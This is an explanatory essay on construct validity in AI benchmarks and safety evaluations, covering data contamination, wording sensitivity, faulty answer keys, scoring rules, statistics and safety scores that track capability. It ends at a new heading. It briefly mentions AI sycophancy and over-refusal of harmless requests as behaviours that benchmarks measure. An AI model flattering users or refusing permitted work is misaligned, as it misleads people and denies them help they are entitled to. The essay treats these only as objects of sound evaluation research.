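# Construct validity failures in AI benchmarks and safety evaluations

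## Stating what a test is meant to measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Kearns points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) that much of the research literature treats these scores as if they were the abilities themselves. For example, a high score on a set of mathematics problems is taken to mean that the model can reason mathematically. Safety evaluation scores can likewise be mistaken for properties such as harmlessness.

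Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence for a claim about the property the test is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955 for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such a property a construct. Intelligence, reasoning and harmlessness are all constructs.

### The parts of a benchmark result

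A score alone does not show what was measured. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark result into four parts that anyone can write down: the construct (which they call the "phenomenon"), the task, the scoring rule, and the claim that people make from the score. Operationalisation is the choice of a task and scoring rule to stand in for the construct.

Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. It is easy for current models, but its parts are simple enough to lay out in full. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer word problems with a short free response. The scoring rule is exact match, which means the final answer must equal the reference answer.

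*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems written by people, of which 1,000 form the test. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person gets. Four batches of two dozen make eight dozen, or 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

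A model earns the point if its final answer is 6. Its working is not scored, although it considerably affects whether the model gets the answer right. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to give the answer with no working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. They acknowledged that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. A model can also reason correctly but make a multiplication error, which is why they gave their models a calculator. They attributed the problems' difficulty to both interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps, which a single score cannot separate.

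None of this makes GSM8K a bad test, but a score of 90% on it does not show that a model is 90% of the way to reasoning mathematically.

### Measuring something nobody can observe

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the standard social-science treatment of this problem to computer science. They start with a property that is easy to observe, a person's height. Measure it several times with a ruler and the readings will differ a little, because the ruler tilts or the eye misjudges the mark. Each reading is the true value plus an error:

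$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

Here $h$ is the person's height, $\hat{h}_n$ is the $n$th reading and $\epsilon_n$ is the error in that reading. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches $h$. This assumption can fail even for height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, and averaging does not remove errors that are always in the same direction.

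With a construct there is a further step. Nobody can hold a ruler to socioeconomic status, so a researcher picks something observable, such as income, and assumes a relationship between the two. Jacobs and Wallach call that assumed relationship a measurement model. Now the result can go wrong even if every income figure is exact: an artist with great wealth and a small income comes out too low. The equation grows a term:

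score = construct + gap between construct and stand-in + random error

Repeating the measurement shrinks only the random error.

Reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, is different from validity. Low reliability casts doubt on a measure's validity. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a statistical model based on students' test scores. Teaching ability is unlikely to change that much in a year. But consistent scores alone are little evidence of validity, because a proxy can misstate the construct by the same amount every time.

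Their recidivism example shows how that happens. COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe, scores defendants in the US justice system from one to ten for their risk of reoffending. The score combines criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. The construct is whether a person will commit another crime. Nobody observes that directly, so the tool's documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years."

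Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because police sometimes arrest people who did nothing and many crimes lead to no arrest. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same rate of offending, but police patrol one much more heavily. Its residents will be arrested more often, and a tool trained on arrests will rate them as higher risk. The tool will give the same result next year, so checking its reliability will not reveal the error. Comparing it with another tool will not reveal the error either if that tool also relies on arrests. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this kind of agreement gives a false sense of security.

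GSM8K has a milder form of the same problem. A model can reach the correct final number through faulty reasoning, or reason soundly and still get the number wrong.

Since no single check can establish validity, Jacobs and Wallach collect seven kinds of evidence for it, and they treat the result as a matter of degree:

- Face validity: do the measurements look plausible?
- Content validity: does the operationalisation cover the whole construct, and nothing outside it?
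- Convergent validity: do the scores agree with other, already validated measures of the same construct?
- Discriminant validity: do the scores track other constructs only as far as those constructs are really related?
- Predictive validity: do the scores predict related facts that did not go into them?
- Hypothesis validity: do the scores support substantive hypotheses about the construct?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people use the scores, and is it acceptable?

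The list is useful because a measure can pass some of these checks and fail others. US health systems have used models that pick patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that cost reflects need. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not in similar health. Cost understates the needs of patients with poor access to care, because they run up smaller bills. Predicted cost therefore looks like a reasonable measure of need on its face but fails the discriminant and predictive checks.

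### Disputes about values and disputes about method

People can disagree about what a construct means, or about how well a test measures it once they agree on the meaning. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate these disagreements with a four-level scheme for getting from an idea to a number. They adapt the scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, and use text that demeans social groups as their example.

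| Level | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Everything people might mean by the term | All groups, and all senses of "demeaning" |
| Defined concept | One explicit definition, tied to things an observer could count | Chosen groups, and chosen language patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease |
| Instrument | The procedure that does the counting | Annotators, their guidelines and a rule for adding up |
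| Measurements | The resulting numbers | A count for each model output |

A dispute about values should be treated as a dispute about how the concept is defined. For example, some of the people concerned may want the definition to cover calling disabled people "inspirational", and better counting won't resolve that disagreement. Once the definition is settled, disputes about method concern the instrument, such as whether sociolinguists would spot the patterns more accurately than crowdworkers, or whether a software bug drops one pattern from the total. Evidence can decide questions like these.

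People often mistake a dispute over what a concept means for one over how to measure it. Angwin and colleagues found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe answered that defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Several papers then showed that a tool like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups' underlying rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach read the dispute as a disagreement over what fairness requires, and the mathematical result supports this reading, because someone has to choose between the standards when both cannot be met. They add that values also enter the technical steps, so the two kinds of dispute are not perfectly separate.

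Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, give only high-level definitions of a stereotype and leave crowdworkers to decide what counts. One worker may count a factually true generalisation as a stereotype while another does not, so the score mixes their different definitions. Mathematics benchmarks also define their targets loosely. The MATH paper refers to "problem-solving abilities", and the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's possible contributions to mathematical research. If a model does well on one benchmark and badly on the other, the gap may reflect the model's weaknesses or just the difference between the two definitions.

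Wallach and colleagues argue that a shared way of defining what is measured makes scores easier to compare. To the objection that current benchmarks are flawed but widely used and good enough, they reply that these benchmarks stop being good enough as AI systems spread into real settings. That seems right when the stakes are high, but for a quick comparison of two prototypes the full procedure may take more effort than it is worth. Theirs is also a position paper, with no trial showing that benchmarks built this way turn out better.

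### Whether a finite test can stand for general ability

Results from a well-defined test can still mislead people about anything outside the test. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers from across machine learning and sorted evaluation failures into internal ones, which undermine a result within a single benchmark, and external ones, which keep a sound result from applying to other problems.

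*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) presents the external worry in its most extreme form. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. After many rooms of oddly assorted exhibits, he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. The paper's main cases are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of computer vision, and GLUE, a set of language tasks that its makers offered as a measure of general language understanding.

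The argument is that every dataset is a finite collection that particular people assembled for some purpose, from the sources they could reach. There is no list of all the things a person might do with language or vision, so no dataset can be a fair sample of them. Success on a dataset is therefore evidence only about that dataset and tasks like it, even if the benchmark is called "general".

A test can serve as a sample of a broader ability only if that ability is defined clearly enough to sample from. A poll of a thousand voters can stand for a whole country because the pollster knows who the voters are. "School word problems that need two to eight steps of arithmetic" describes a population well enough to sample from, but "understanding" does not. One could also argue that a benchmark measures something broader because models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on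 others, though Kearns finds that the shared factor behind such scores largely tracks model size.

Raji and colleagues accept that a benchmark is useful for comparing systems on a specific, well-described task, but they object to treating it as a measure of general progress. For wider questions, they recommend also using other methods, such as audits, adversarial testing and suites of tests that probe particular behaviours.

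In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) turn that concession into a working rule that evaluators should judge the claim being made by how far it goes beyond the evidence. Suppose an AI system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately. One person might conclude that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The second conclusion needs far more support because expert-level reasoning is a construct, whereas a tester can observe textbook accuracy directly. On this view, a benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning can still be good evidence for a narrower claim.

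### What benchmark papers do in practice

The review by Bean and colleagues is the broadest check on how often researchers take these steps. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow those to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

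Of those papers, 78.2% define what they measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so roughly four in ten papers have a widely accepted definition. Of all the papers, 53.4% offer any evidence that the benchmark is valid, and 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth use complete real-world tasks. Readily available data was the only source of items for 12.3% of the papers and a partial source for another 27.0%.

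However, when asked whether a paper's claims stayed within its own definition, the reviewers answered yes 435 times and no 18 times, according to the review's appendix. Benchmark authors seem to seldom claim more than their own definitions support. The problem lies more in loose definitions, and perhaps in what other people later say about the scores.

These percentages cover only papers from 2018 to 2024, and the search would miss a benchmark that an AI company released without peer review, or one described in words other than the search terms. Bean and colleagues checked the model's screening against human judgement on only 50 papers. They also had two reviewers code each of 46 papers to measure consistency. Average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random answers would give.

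Agreement on whether a paper defines its construct was below that average, at just 0.073. The two reviewers gave the same answer 53.7% of the time, whereas two people who each said yes at random to 78.2% of papers would agree about 66% of the time. The sample is small, but the 78.2% figure is clearly unreliable. Agreement was 0.317 on whether a definition is contested and 0.305 on whether the authors assess validity.

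Popular accounts have blurred the finding further. Bean, Hafner and colleagues write in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), makes a similar claim. The review's own figures imply that about 22% gave no definition and another 37% gave a contested one.

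From the review Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations, with a checklist for each, and tried them out on GSM8K.

| Recommendation | What it involves | How GSM8K fares |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise definition, state what it excludes, and measure its parts separately | Clear scope, but one score for both reading and reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for side skills, such as producing a required format | Arithmetic slips can lower the score; the calculator is not part of the benchmark |
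| Build a representative dataset | Sample items from a stated range of tasks, check their quality, and vary the wording | Diverse, human-checked items, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Report where items came from and what changed | Not an issue, since the items were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for leaked items and keep some back | No held-out set, and no marker text to help detect leaks |
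| Use statistics to compare models | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | Large sample, with several runs and standard deviations |
| Analyse errors | Find out whether failures come from the construct or from something else | None |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why these tasks and this scoring rule suit the construct | Compared with earlier mathematics datasets, but not linked to reasoning in general |

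They do not expect any benchmark to satisfy every item on the checklist, and they suggest that authors publish the completed checklist with a reason for each gap. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade school mathematics questions, but they want more clarity when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". They also think contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, has probably helped raise scores over the years.

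## Checking the score: leaked questions, wording, scoring and chance

A faulty test can give a misleading score even when the construct is well defined. Contamination is the first fault to rule out, because a model that has already seen the answers can score well without having the ability being tested.

### Leaked questions

Developers train models on text from the web, which includes many benchmarks and their answers, so a model may have seen the questions before it is tested. An early case involved GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 with high scores on professional exams. The software engineer Horace He noticed that it solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a site for coding competitions, but 0 out of 10 recent ones.

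Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor followed this up in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023). GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and they found that it regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. A rise in difficulty is unlikely to explain so sharp a break within a week. When given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from.

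This did not undermine OpenAI's reported Codeforces result, because OpenAI had used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did poorly. The exams were the concern, because nobody had a clean way to split their questions by date. To look for leaks, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters and searched the training data for exact matches. It then discarded the questions that matched and scored the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this search would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. They suggested measuring how close two texts are in meaning, but conceded that there is no objective point at which two questions become too similar. Their tests show that GPT-4 had memorised coding problems, but do not measure how much leaks raised its exam scores.

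OpenAI later stopped using its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, partly because of leaks. The benchmark has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and the model must fix a reported issue so that the code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's ID.

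Leaked knowledge also seems to have helped models pass. The tests for one problem required a parameter, "edit_only", that the problem statement did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

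Evaluators can compare scores on items from before and after a model's training cutoff, as with Codeforces, or keep the test private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs benchmarks on new models, now bases 60% of its main index on evaluations with private test sets or held-out answers. But outsiders cannot check a private test's questions for mistakes.

### Wording and shortcuts

Benchmark authors usually word each question in only one way. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that wording mattered, but their evidence was a single business school exam question that Melanie Mitchell had altered and put to GPT-3.5. They called for a more elaborate experiment, and researchers have since run many. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

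In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) generated about 20 rewordings of each problem in three benchmarks and tested eight fairly small open models on them. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K with the original wording. Its score fell to 38.2% when a problem counted only if the model got the original and every rewording right, and rose to 99.2% when one right answer was enough.

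The 38.2% figure looks worse than it is, because a model can have a low worst-case score and a high average. A model that answered each of 20 rewordings correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Some rewordings may also be faulty. One turned a problem about the thickness of four books into a string of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which would be correct if the rewording had dropped a number. Thakur and colleagues relied on a language model to catch such errors and did not measure its agreement with people.

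Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of it to rigid answer matching, which rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. Rigid matching cannot explain all of the results in *The Wording Effect*, where a judge model accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. An evaluator who tries several wordings and reports the average and spread of the scores will at least show how much the choice of wording matters.

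Models can also exploit patterns that question writers leave by accident, known as annotation artefacts. In the language benchmark SNLI, models must say whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences, and they often used words like "nobody" in contradictions. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone, and it was right about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. The second sentence alone doesn't show how it relates to the first, so the classifier must have used the artefacts. Hiding an essential part of each question is therefore an easy way to test for shortcuts.

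In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Samuel Bowman and George Dahl doubted the proposal to fix benchmarks by collecting items adversarially, which means keeping only those that a current model gets wrong. This filter removes items that test skills the model has already mastered, even if those skills are central to the construct. The remaining items sample one model's weaknesses, so a low score on them is partly a result of the selection.

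The same caution applies to hard subsets of current benchmarks. Artificial Analysis drops 30 of the 70 research-level physics questions in CritPt v2, the ones that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. The other 40 distinguish strong models better, but GPT-6 Astra's score of 72% on them is not an estimate of its accuracy on all 70, which would probably be higher.

### Wrong answer keys

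Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. HLE's own paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes the solutions as unambiguous and easy to verify. But the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The experts who originally reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully.

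Scale AI reports that the makers removed errors flagged in a bug bounty that ended in March 2025, but reviews in 2026 still found many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) identifies incorrect or unphysical reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions. Other questions have more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, requires a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer is based on 10 million, so a model that uses the equally standard 1 million is marked wrong.

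Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole set for Alibaba. They passed 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed parts of an item other than the answer, and some questions were beyond the reviewers' expertise, so it doesn't follow that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or answer had been faulty. Part of the gain may come from the method, because the reviewers used answers from leading models to help find errors and suggest repairs, which could shift the answer key towards answers that models tend to give.

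HLE-Diamond, an official refined version of HLE, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% overall, with 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge. The overall score alone would hide this 20-point difference between the two abilities. Scores on HLE-Diamond and the original HLE are not directly comparable because the question sets differ.

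Even careful expert review can miss many faulty problems. Three software engineers had checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but when OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, it found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working code for lacking a function name that the problem never mentioned. OpenAI had picked these 138 because its model o3 did not solve them consistently, so the rate for the full set is probably lower. But the 82 faulty problems it found make up at least 16% of the full set. If no model could pass those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without leaks would be about 84%, and a score well above that would have been a reason to suspect leaks. The best model had already reached 80.9%.

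### Scoring rules

The scoring rule can affect whether progress looks gradual or sudden. Some researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in small models and seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (tokens are the word pieces that a model writes one at a time) and the scoring rule is exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of earning the point is $p^{10}$:

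| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A nine-point gain in per-token accuracy can become a 55-point gain on a benchmark that counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jumps became smooth improvement.

Jason Wei, who led the original paper on emergent abilities, replied that exact success is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is useless even though it is close. Both sides have a point. Partial credit is better for forecasting, since it shows progress before the exact-match score moves, but exact match is better for deciding whether a model is ready for a job that allows no mistakes.

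*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies an even stricter rule to simple tasks, because users who automate work need a model to succeed every time. Its elementary problems come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get all four variants in a family right. Four independent attempts at 97% each would all succeed about 89% of the time, so most of the drop follows from requiring four successes.

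All-or-nothing scoring is now common in harder tests too. In GDP.pdf, models answer questions about long documents, and an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The leading model's score of 33% therefore means that about a third of its answers met every criterion, though it may have met far more than a third of the individual criteria.

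### Model judges and public votes

Many answers are too varied for exact matching, so evaluators often use another language model as a judge. On HLE-Diamond, the judge has the fairly narrow job of deciding whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. Judging the quality of a report leaves more room for error. Evaluators can check a judge by having people grade some of the same answers and measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no such measure for any raters, human or machine. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so the share across the field may differ.

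The choice of judge can substantially change the results. When Thakur and colleagues replaced the models that wrote, checked and graded their rewordings, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%. The ranking of the tested models by fragility barely changed, which suggests that comparisons between models are more trustworthy here than the absolute figures.

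Chatbot Arena instead relies on visitors, who see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some large companies could test many private variants and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants have scores with independent random errors, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. The arena's operators replied that a company that chooses to submit fewer variants is not being treated unfairly. That reply addresses fairness, but the winning variant's published score will still be too high on average unless it comes from new votes collected after the variant is chosen.

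### Chance

Random error also affects ordinary comparisons between two models. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 items right and model B gets 415, for scores of 80% and 83%. If the two scores came from independent samples of items, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500} + \frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{500}} \approx 0.025$$

or about 2.5 points. The 3-point gap is then only 1.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence that B is better.

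But this calculation ignores that both models answered the same items. Suppose both models get 380 items right and 65 wrong. These items don't show which model is better. Of the other 55, A alone gets 20 right and B alone gets 35. If the models were equally good, each of these 55 would be like a coin toss, and B's lead of 15 would have a standard error of $\sqrt{55}$, or about 7.4 items. The lead is now about 2.0 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, roughly one time in 20. This paired test requires the results for each item, which is a good reason to publish them.

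An error bar also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published as AI 800-3 by NIST, the US standards agency. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the test's fixed set of items, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those.

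With $n$ items and $K$ runs of each, the squared standard errors are roughly

$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{W}{nK} \qquad \text{generalized: } \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nK}$$

Here $W$ is the variation between repeated runs on the same item, and $B$ is the variation between items in how likely the model is to succeed. More runs shrink only the terms with $W$. A model that scores 80% on 500 items and gives the same answers every time has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%, with no random error. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, that 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, because another 500 items might have been easier or harder.

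Two models can differ clearly on the questions in a benchmark even when it is unclear how they would compare on similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that this happens for some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The problem is serious for small tests. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 72% to 69% on the 40 hard CritPt questions, a gap of about one question. Running each question five times gives a steadier result on those 40, but it cannot show how the models would compare on another 40.

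Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty together. In tests with 22 AI models on three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower error bars, but it requires more assumptions. The difficulty estimates can also help identify items worth rechecking. But any estimate of generalized accuracy depends on the items being a fair sample of similar ones, and even a very precise score may not measure what the benchmark is meant to measure.

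## Checking that a safety score measures safety

Researchers can check convergent and discriminant validity by testing whether benchmarks for one construct rank models more alike than benchmarks for different constructs do.

### Comparing rankings

The check has four steps:

1. Score many models on many benchmarks.
2. Group the benchmarks by the construct that their authors name.
3. For each pair of benchmarks, calculate how closely their rankings of the models agree.
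4. Compare agreement within the groups with agreement between them.

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Suppose two tests rank five models in the same order, except that the top two models swap places and so do the bottom two. Four models have each moved one place, so $\sum d^2$ is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

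Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran this check with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from mid-ranked ones and four whose scores depended heavily on answer formatting, which left 48. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked models similarly, even when one was labeled a reasoning test and another a knowledge test. Safety benchmarks often produced different rankings even when they shared a label. Among tests of refusal, safety detection or bias, many pairs had correlations near or below zero.

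Weak agreement does not prove that the tests are bad, because a concept can have several parts. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. People may also disagree about what is safe. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Some saw disagreement between human raters as a fault to fix, and others saw it as a sign that safety means different things to different people. Whatever the cause of the weak agreement, a good score on one bias benchmark is poor evidence that a model would do well on another, so a claim should name the benchmark and not just "bias".

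Tests may also agree for reasons unrelated to the construct. Desai and colleagues took benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal and predicted the correlation between each pair from whether they shared a label and whether they shared an answer format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they divided formats only into those with a model judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for label fell to about zero. Of the three labels, only refusal concerns safety, so the figures may not hold for safety benchmarks in general. Still, agreement between two tests is better evidence when their formats differ.

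### Finding the mislabelled tests

The same data can show when a single benchmark has been put in the wrong group. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable", because the passage gives no evidence either way. A model might choose John because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons poorly about what the passage supports.

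BBQ's accuracy score cannot separate these two causes. Desai and colleagues found that its average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models. *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 100 models on 16 benchmarks by the research institute Ai2, also found that BBQ aligned much more with general reasoning than with safety. Ai2 concludes that BBQ's score mixes several signals, not that the benchmark is necessarily flawed.

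Once correlations have identified a suspect benchmark, someone has to read its items. Blodgett and colleagues catalogued pitfalls in fairness datasets in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), which Desai and colleagues cite among earlier warnings about validity. A later test, DecodingTrust-Fair, has a problem that is easy to follow. The model must predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from attributes such as age, education, race and gender. The score is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts a high income, and a smaller difference counts as fairer.

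Suppose 30% of the men in the data and 10% of the women earn that much. A model that predicts every income correctly has a gap of 20 points, while a model that guesses at random has a gap of about zero and so looks fairer. This may explain why DecodingTrust-Fair correlates negatively with knowledge benchmarks, and more strongly than it does with bias benchmarks. The score does not show whether a model has learned a stereotype. A company might still want equal predictions for both groups, but that is a choice about what fairness requires.

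Tests of over-refusal, which penalise models for refusing harmless requests, do better. OR-Bench correlated far more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Over-refusal scores also tend to fall as refusal scores rise, so averaging the two can hide how a model behaves. A model that refuses everything gets 100% on refusal and 0% on over-refusal, and a model that refuses nothing gets the reverse, so both average 50%.

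### Safety scores that track general capability

A safety benchmark may also rise simply because models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use their title word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. To measure the risk, they first gave each model a single capability score from 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

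Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$, rescaled so that every benchmark has the same mean and spread. The weights $w_j$ come from the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. For the 26 chat models, this combination captured 70.8% of the variation in scores. Ren and colleagues then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.

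| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
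| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks in their study closely track capability. Developers could raise scores on these benchmarks simply by training a larger model.

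The choice of scoring rule alone can make a calibration score correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term that depends on accuracy. Suppose one model always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always reports 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their Brier scores equal the second term, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better score. Across language models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for the Brier score and 0.201 for a measure of calibration error alone.

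A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. For example, a more capable driving system may crash less often, and avoiding crashes is a real safety property. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should then work on problems that larger models will not fix. The correlation is therefore more useful for judging what caused an improvement than for judging whether the improvement is real.

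A low correlation proves little too, because random scores wouldn't correlate with anything. The correlations also depend on the models tested, which date from 2024 or earlier and range from very small to fairly large. They could be weaker among today's leading models, which differ less in capability.

On BBQ, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 for questions where the passage supplies the answer, but −0.37 for ambiguous ones. The Maria and John question is ambiguous, so the negative correlation does not fit well with the idea that better reasoning leads models to the right answer on such questions. The two studies used different models and may have scored the questions differently. An evaluator who reports BBQ should at least give separate scores for the two sets of questions.

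### Whether one score measures one thing

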